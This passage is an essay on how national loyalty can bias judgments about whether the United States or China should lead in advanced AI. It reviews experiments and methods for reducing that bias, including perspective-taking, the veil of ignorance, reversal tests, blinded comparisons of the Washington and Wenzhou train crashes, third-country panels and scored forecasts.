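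Greaves explores representing this state of mind with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose backing an American lead would do either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, and the engineer thinks the evidence supports any probability from 40% to 70% that it would do good. With a probability of *p*, the expected value is 20*p* − 10, which runs from −2 to +4. If she then finds an extra benefit worth 1 unit, the range becomes −1 to +5, and she still can't say whether backing it is better. If the options had been tied because she was exactly 50% sure, the expected value would have been 0, and the extra unit would have settled the matter.

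It isn't obvious what someone in this position should do. Under the most liberal rule Greaves considers, an option is permissible unless some other option does better under every probability in the set, so the engineer could back the American lead or decline to. A stricter rule permits an option only if no other does better under any of the probabilities, which would rule out both choices. Greaves also takes seriously the reply that a rational person should settle on one probability and act on it. The engineer could then choose 55% and back the American lead, but she would have trouble explaining why she hadn't chosen 45%.

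### Whether anyone can judge effects this large

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), a forum post that restates an argument he had developed by 2025, draws the much more sweeping conclusion that no one is ever justified in preferring one action to another on the ground that it is better for everyone. He argues that such a preference requires grounds to expect that the action's total consequences, for all time and everywhere, would look better to an ideal reasoner. A person whose understanding of those consequences is too coarse has no such grounds, and he holds that everyone's understanding is too coarse, partly because there are important possibilities that nobody has thought of.

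He doesn't think this undermines ordinary decisions. People can trust their intuitions when they understand how something works and have a record of success with similar problems, as a surgeon does when she removes an appendix. Nobody has that understanding or record for steering a civilisation through the arrival of superintelligence, and the results so far are discouraging. OpenAI's founders, for example, may have intensified the race they feared. Some people who favoured an American victory have also become less sure that an American project would be much better than a Chinese one. They always knew that racing was dangerous, and now that the benefit looks smaller, the danger may outweigh it.

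One objection is that intuitions about large effects only have to be slightly better than chance to be worth following. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence that they are, and that they may reflect something other than the truth, such as which possibilities people happen to think of. National loyalty would be another such influence. An American can't defend her intuition that an American lead is best by saying that intuitions are usually better than chance, because that is the claim in doubt.

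Another objection is that some actions are obviously better for the world than others, so an argument that denies this must be wrong. DiGiovanni answers that nobody can just see which action has better total consequences, because that depends on weighing them all. But few people will accept that they have no impartial reason to think preventing a nuclear war would be better for the world than starting one. His first premise seems the most doubtful, because someone can care about everyone and still give less weight to consequences she knows nothing about. He lists this as one possible way to avoid his conclusion.

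The engineer can still reach conclusions on narrower questions after correcting for bias, such as which government is more likely to use AI against its own critics over the next ten years, or which companies' models are harder to misuse. Past conduct and current models provide direct evidence on these questions, and her answers may stay the same even if the correction for loyalty is large. These answers don't settle which country should lead, because a country could do well on both questions and still provoke a disastrous race.

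Even if DiGiovanni is right, she would still have reasons to act that don't depend on the total consequences. He mentions honesty and compassion. She could object to the internment of Uyghurs, or refuse to exaggerate a Chinese threat to help her employer, without knowing how the next thousand years will go. She could also still want her own country to lead because it is hers.

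## Which procedures reduce the bias

Someone who suspects that loyalty has affected her judgment can try to think differently or change the conditions in which she judges. Most advice is about thinking differently, and it has a mixed record.

### Imagining the other side's view

The usual advice is to imagine how things look to the other side. This idea influenced the foreign policy of the last two Democratic US administrations, according to *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*. An American who understands why Beijing fears American AI should be less likely to see every Chinese data centre as preparation for an attack.

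Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested the advice in parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, published in 2024. Respondents in both countries considered a confrontation in the South China Sea or Hawaii, and they thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively. Asking some of them to consider the other side's perceptions first made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate.

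In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph, Abbe (2026) explains that the Chinese respondents saw conciliation as a sign of weakness. Someone who already believes that a rival wants to dominate her country may imagine only plans for domination when she takes the rival's perspective. Abbe also describes an experiment in which students in Zhejiang sent a partner more money after taking the partner's perspective in a cooperative game, but less after doing so in a competitive one.

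*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reanalysed data from experiments in both countries and found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, so the backfire may depend on the analysis or the scenario. The original data are also from 2016, and American opinion of China has worsened since then, despite a recent partial recovery. Abbe thinks Americans might now react more as the Chinese respondents did.

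Reminders about the situation don't seem to help much either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed people in both countries in 2020 and 2023. They prompted respondents to think about one of four things that should ease mutual suspicion: that defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, that the two economies depend on each other, that both countries have nuclear weapons, or that each side's fear increases the other's. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. A brief survey prompt is a weak treatment, though, and years of working with Chinese colleagues might do more.

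People may also imagine the other side wrongly. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, asked some Americans why they considered climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, and asked others to guess those people's reasons. Guessers who shared the belief in the danger did better than chance. The others didn't, even though their guesses showed signs of effort, and thinking about the worried people's emotions first didn't help. Everyone in the study was guessing about fellow Americans, so an American who sees no danger in an American lead in AI will probably find it even harder to guess why an engineer in Chengdu does.

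Americans and Chinese may typically make different mistakes. Abbe describes a task in which a partner gave instructions about objects on a grid, some visible to only one of the two people. American students failed to fully consider the partner's view in 24% of trials, while Chinese students almost never did. A similar study found the same errors in British and Taiwanese participants, so culture may matter less than the first result suggests. But if Abbe is right, American readers should mainly check whether they have assumed that Chinese officials think as they do, and Chinese readers should check whether they have mistaken an American concession for a trick.

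Asking people what they think is more reliable than imagining it. Abbe recommends a US Army exercise with four boxes: how we see ourselves, how we see them, how they see us, and how they see themselves. American analysts could fill in all four for AI and then ask Chinese readers to correct the last two. If the Chinese readers barely recognise themselves in the answers, the analysts will have learned something they wouldn't have learned just by trying harder.

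### Recalling what one's own side has done

In May 2021 Belarus forced a Ryanair flight to land in Minsk and arrested a dissident on board. When the United States and the European Union protested, Russia's foreign ministry replied that in 2013 the United States had forced down the Bolivian president's plane while looking for Edward Snowden. This kind of reply, known as whataboutism, is usually an attempt to change the subject, but it can also supply facts that a reader loyal to one side had overlooked.

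An experiment later that year measured its effect on 2,452 American adults. They read two scenarios set in 2027, in which Russia, Turkey or Germany mistreated refugees or secretly gave $60 million to a French presidential candidate. The United States condemned the conduct and promised to punish it. The accused government then made no comment, denied the charge or cited something the United States had done.

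| American conduct cited | Fall in approval of the US response | Fall in support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | 18 points | 10 points |
| Similar but decades old | 13 points | 9 points |
| Unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | 7 points | No clear change |

The falls are relative to "no comment". They were about as large when Russia made the accusation as when Germany did, which is encouraging because it suggests Americans will consider an unwelcome fact about their country even when a rival raises it. The Americans also gave more weight to closer comparisons, as they should. In the scenarios, however, independent fact-checkers had confirmed the American conduct, so the experiment doesn't show how well people resist false comparisons.

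But American misconduct doesn't make the refugees any safer. It may weaken the US government's standing to criticise, but it doesn't make the criticism false. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* notes that people who recognise they lack standing to blame others are more likely to keep their criticism to themselves. That might improve a quarrel between neighbours, but in an argument about who should control advanced AI, it could lead Americans to stop mentioning Xinjiang because of the National Security Agency's mass surveillance.

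Each fact is better used as evidence about the country responsible for it. The Chinese government's conduct in Xinjiang is evidence of what it might do with advanced AI, and the NSA's surveillance programmes are evidence of what the American government might do. Neither cancels the other, and one may be worse. A comparison should also include every case of the same kind in both countries over the same period, since either side can always find one case that embarrasses the other.

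Reminding people of their own side's conduct works best when they are applying a double standard. *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims* (Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola, 2020) found that pointing out people's tendency to blame Muslims collectively, but not members of their own group, lastingly reduced hostility. The same approach could help someone who holds ordinary Chinese researchers responsible for their government but would never hold herself responsible for hers.

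### Reversing the result, the nationality or the starting point

In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the 1979 capital punishment experiment with new instructions. Asking participants to be as fair and objective as possible made no difference. The bias against unwelcome studies largely disappeared when participants were told to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

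A reader of the US government's test of DeepSeek's model can ask whether she would have accepted the method if the American models had done worse. This is an imagined swap experiment, so it depends on her predicting her own reaction honestly. It can also backfire if she tries to list too many reasons for the opposite result. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to list many reasons for a different outcome could become more convinced of the original one, apparently because they took their difficulty in finding reasons to mean there were few.

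Another method is to reason as if one didn't know one's nationality. The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's place in society. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) found that people who first reasoned this way made more impartial choices, including in a real decision about where to donate. Merely taking other people's perspectives didn't explain the effect.

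Marketplace's *want to be fair try ignorance* (2020) describes a test in which Americans chose between giving $200 to cure one American of blindness and giving it to cure two Indians. Some first imagined having a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians. Those who did were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

For AI, the veil would give someone roughly a 4% chance of being American, a 17% chance of being Chinese and a 79% chance of being neither. Here is how an American might fill in the effects of each country's lead, in invented units:

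| | Effect on Americans | Effect on Chinese people | Effect on everyone else | Average behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American lead | +10 | −5 | +2 | 1.13 |
| Chinese lead | −10 | +5 | +1 | 1.24 |

She rates an American lead 20 points better than a Chinese lead for Americans, but behind the veil of ignorance the Chinese lead scores very slightly higher. If she raises her estimate of an American lead's effect on everyone else from 2 to 3, the average for an American lead rises to 1.92 and the order reverses. So the veil removes partiality but leaves her beliefs about the rest of the world unchanged, and loyalty may have shaped those too.

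The veil of ignorance may be more useful for choosing rules than for choosing a leader. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes Iason Gabriel's proposal to use it to select principles for governing AI. Americans and Chinese people who don't know which country will lead both have reason to want inspections, a way for foreigners to challenge decisions, and limits on surveillance. They could agree on these rules even if they disagree about who deserves to win.

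The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised a different check in 2006, for bias towards the status quo. They suggest asking anyone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad whether decreasing it would be bad too. If she says yes, she needs to explain why the present level is the best one. If she can't, she may prefer it only because she is used to it.

The reversal test can be adapted to countries. A researcher could ask an American whether control of the most capable AI should move from the United States to Canada, then ask her to imagine that Canada already has it and say whether it should move to the United States. If she opposes both moves, she may reasonably think that any move is dangerous. If she opposes the first and supports the second, she thinks American control is better than Canadian control. The argument that democracies should lead doesn't support that preference,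 because both countries are democracies. She might have another reason, such as America's greater ability to protect a lab from foreign spies. If she can't find one, she probably prefers American control more because it is American than because it is democratic.

All these methods need the cooperation of the person whose judgment is in doubt. Appeals may also work least well on the most loyal people. According to the University of Hong Kong, Samuel Chan and Kai Quek tested methods that the Chinese government uses to contain anti-foreign feeling. The methods made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they didn't always change how people felt. They were less effective on highly patriotic citizens unless the government was obviously trying to persuade them.

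### Choosing the criteria before the country

The best evidence for a method that doesn't rely on willpower comes from hiring. In *Constructed Criteria*, the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked people to assess men and women for jobs associated with one sex, such as police chief. Participants rated the men's and women's strengths similarly, but decided that the job required whatever qualifications the applicant of the preferred sex had. When they had to commit to the criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

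Weights matter as much as criteria. Imagine two governments with these scores out of 10:

| | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Courts can restrain the leaders | 8 | 2 |
| Officials can stop a dangerous system quickly | 4 | 7 |
| Other countries share the benefits | 5 | 6 |

If the courts get half the weight and the other two criteria a quarter each, A wins by 6.25 to 4.25. If the courts get a fifth and the others two fifths each, B wins by 5.6 to 5.2. Both sets of weights are defensible, so anyone who sees the scores before setting the weights can choose the winner.

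Everyone already knows roughly how the United States and China would score, so an American who gives courts half the weight knows which country that will help, even if the countries are named only later. One answer is to publish the result for every reasonable set of weights. If the other two criteria are weighted equally, A is ahead whenever courts count for more than a quarter of the total. The two sides can then argue about whether courts deserve that much weight, which is a clearer disagreement than the one they started with.

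Criteria also have to be specific. Hiring professionals sometimes use "fit" to get around the formal requirements, and people comparing governments could use "shares our values" in the same way. A criterion such as "officials obeyed at least nine in ten court rulings against them" is harder to misuse.

### A blinded comparison of two train crashes

Hiding the countries' names should help people apply the criteria evenly. Two rail accidents make a good test of this, because automatic signalling failed in both. In June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into another that the signalling system had failed to detect. In July 2011 a high-speed train near Wenzhou, in eastern China, hit the train ahead after lightning damaged badly designed signalling equipment.

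| | Washington | Wenzhou | Both blinded files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Faulty track circuit | Lightning and a design flaw | "A signalling failure" |
| Deaths | 9 | 40 | "Fewer than 50" |
| Final report | After about 13 months | After about 5 months | Times unchanged |
| Investigator | An independent federal agency | A team chosen by the cabinet | Hard to disguise |
| Reporting | Newspapers investigated freely | Propaganda officials restricted coverage | Hard to disguise |

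Blinding works well for the first three rows. An assessor can't tell which government is which from the cause or the timing, and may be surprised to learn later that the Chinese report came out sooner. The Chinese report also named 54 officials for punishment, whereas the American agency could only recommend changes.

The last two rows reveal the countries. Readers who followed the news in 2011 would also recognise the Wenzhou crash if told that workers buried part of the wreckage near the track soon afterwards. Officials said this was to make room for rescue equipment, but many Chinese people suspected a cover-up.

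Leaving these facts out would make the files anonymous but misleading, because the facts that identify a country are often the ones that matter most in deciding whether to trust it. The Chinese file would contain a prompt report and dozens of officials disciplined, while the other would contain a slow report by an agency with little power. Without the censorship in the file, an assessor could easily conclude that China handled its accident better.

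Decoy cases can make it harder for assessors to guess which country a file describes. For example, after a 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor released radioactive material over England, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report on it. If the files included this case, an assessor who read about secrecy couldn't simply assume the country was China, because the set would contain a democracy that hid information.

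Having each assessor score the files twice would also help. She first scores them blind and guesses the countries. Then she learns the names and may change her scores, but has to give a reason that someone else can check. If she lowers Wenzhou from 6 to 3 because Chinese censors have restricted coverage of other accidents too, her reason is relevant and the new score may be better. If she writes only that she doesn't trust Beijing, the first score should stand.

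The comparison should use a fixed rule to select accidents, such as including every fatal signalling failure since 2000, so that nobody can pick the most embarrassing ones. Even a complete list of known accidents would favour secretive governments, because it would omit the failures they had hidden. Nobody can hide a railway carriage hanging from a viaduct, but a lab might be able to hide an AI system that deceived its developers. The comparison can therefore show how governments behave once the public knows about a failure, but not how many failures remain hidden.

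### Who should do the judging

A panel drawn mainly from third countries would have fewer members loyal to either side, though it wouldn't be neutral. In a 2005 study of votes at the International Court of Justice, Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them. Judges also favoured countries about as rich as their own. A panel on AI should therefore include people from rich and poor countries, and from countries with different security ties. Americans and Chinese people could correct factual errors without having a vote.

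Diversity alone may do little to reduce bias once the panel starts talking. Kertzer and other colleagues ran three large group experiments on biases that make people more hawkish in foreign policy. They found that groups were as biased as individuals, and that diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones. In a later experiment, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less after receiving new information. Panellists should probably submit their scores and reasons privately before they meet. If the discussion then moves everyone in one direction, the panel can check whether a new fact caused the shift.

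Opponents can also study a question together. An American researcher who favours an American lead and a Chinese researcher who favours a Chinese one would agree beforehand on the question, the data and what each result would mean. They might examine whether either government has ever delayed an AI release for safety reasons. Each would have an incentive to catch the other's tricks. They might still share an interest in concluding that one of their two countries should lead, so someone from a third country should help choose the question.

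War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a pilot project in which experts from different schools of thought put odds on how US–Chinese relations would have gone if certain events had turned out differently. They agreed surprisingly often that different outcomes at supposed turning points would have changed little. Stating odds makes it easier to see where experts disagree. But nobody can rerun history to find out who was right, and agreement could reflect a shared mistake.

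We can score forecasts against what happens. An American might forecast 50 events that would reflect well on her government's handling of AI and 50 similar ones for China's. If she gives the American events an average chance of 60% and only 40% happen, she has overrated her government by 20 points. If she gives the Chinese events an average chance of 20% and 35% happen, she has underrated China's by 15. With 50 events in each set, chance could produce a gap of about 14 points, so the 15-point gap is only just large enough to take seriously. She would need many more questions, or many more forecasters, to measure a small bias.

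Even a forecaster with no measurable bias on such questions could be wrong about how a government would use superintelligence.

### Which evidence a loyal judge can bend

This list orders the evidence roughly by how hard it is to interpret in favor of one's own country or group, from hardest to easiest. The order doesn't reflect whether the facts are true. The repression in Xinjiang, for instance, is well documented, but people can still disagree about how much it implies for a Kenyan who uses Chinese AI.

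| Kind of evidence | What a loyal judge can still choose |
|---|---|
| 1. Scored forecasts | Which events to forecast |
| 2. Identical tests of every lab's models | Which test to emphasise |
| 3. Complete records of a kind of conduct, such as every court ruling that officials defied | What counts as an instance |
| 4. Blinded ratings by people in third countries | What goes into the files |
| 5. Ratings by the same people when they know the names | Which countries to ask |
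| 6. Individual historical cases | Which cases to cite and what they imply |
| 7. Leaders' statements of their intentions | Whom to believe |
| 8. Imagined scenarios | Almost everything |

Ranking the kinds by how directly they address the question would nearly reverse the order. A scenario can describe what a government does with superintelligence in 2030, while a scored forecast might concern next year's chip exports. People have to rely partly on the lower rows because nobody has controlled advanced AI before.

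However, they can find out how much they rely on those rows. An American who is 80% confident that an American lead would be best for everyone could set aside rows 6 to 8 and estimate again from the first five. If her confidence falls to 55%, most of it came from cases she selected, promises she chose to believe and futures she imagined, and she should show those parts of her argument to a Brazilian or Chinese critic first.
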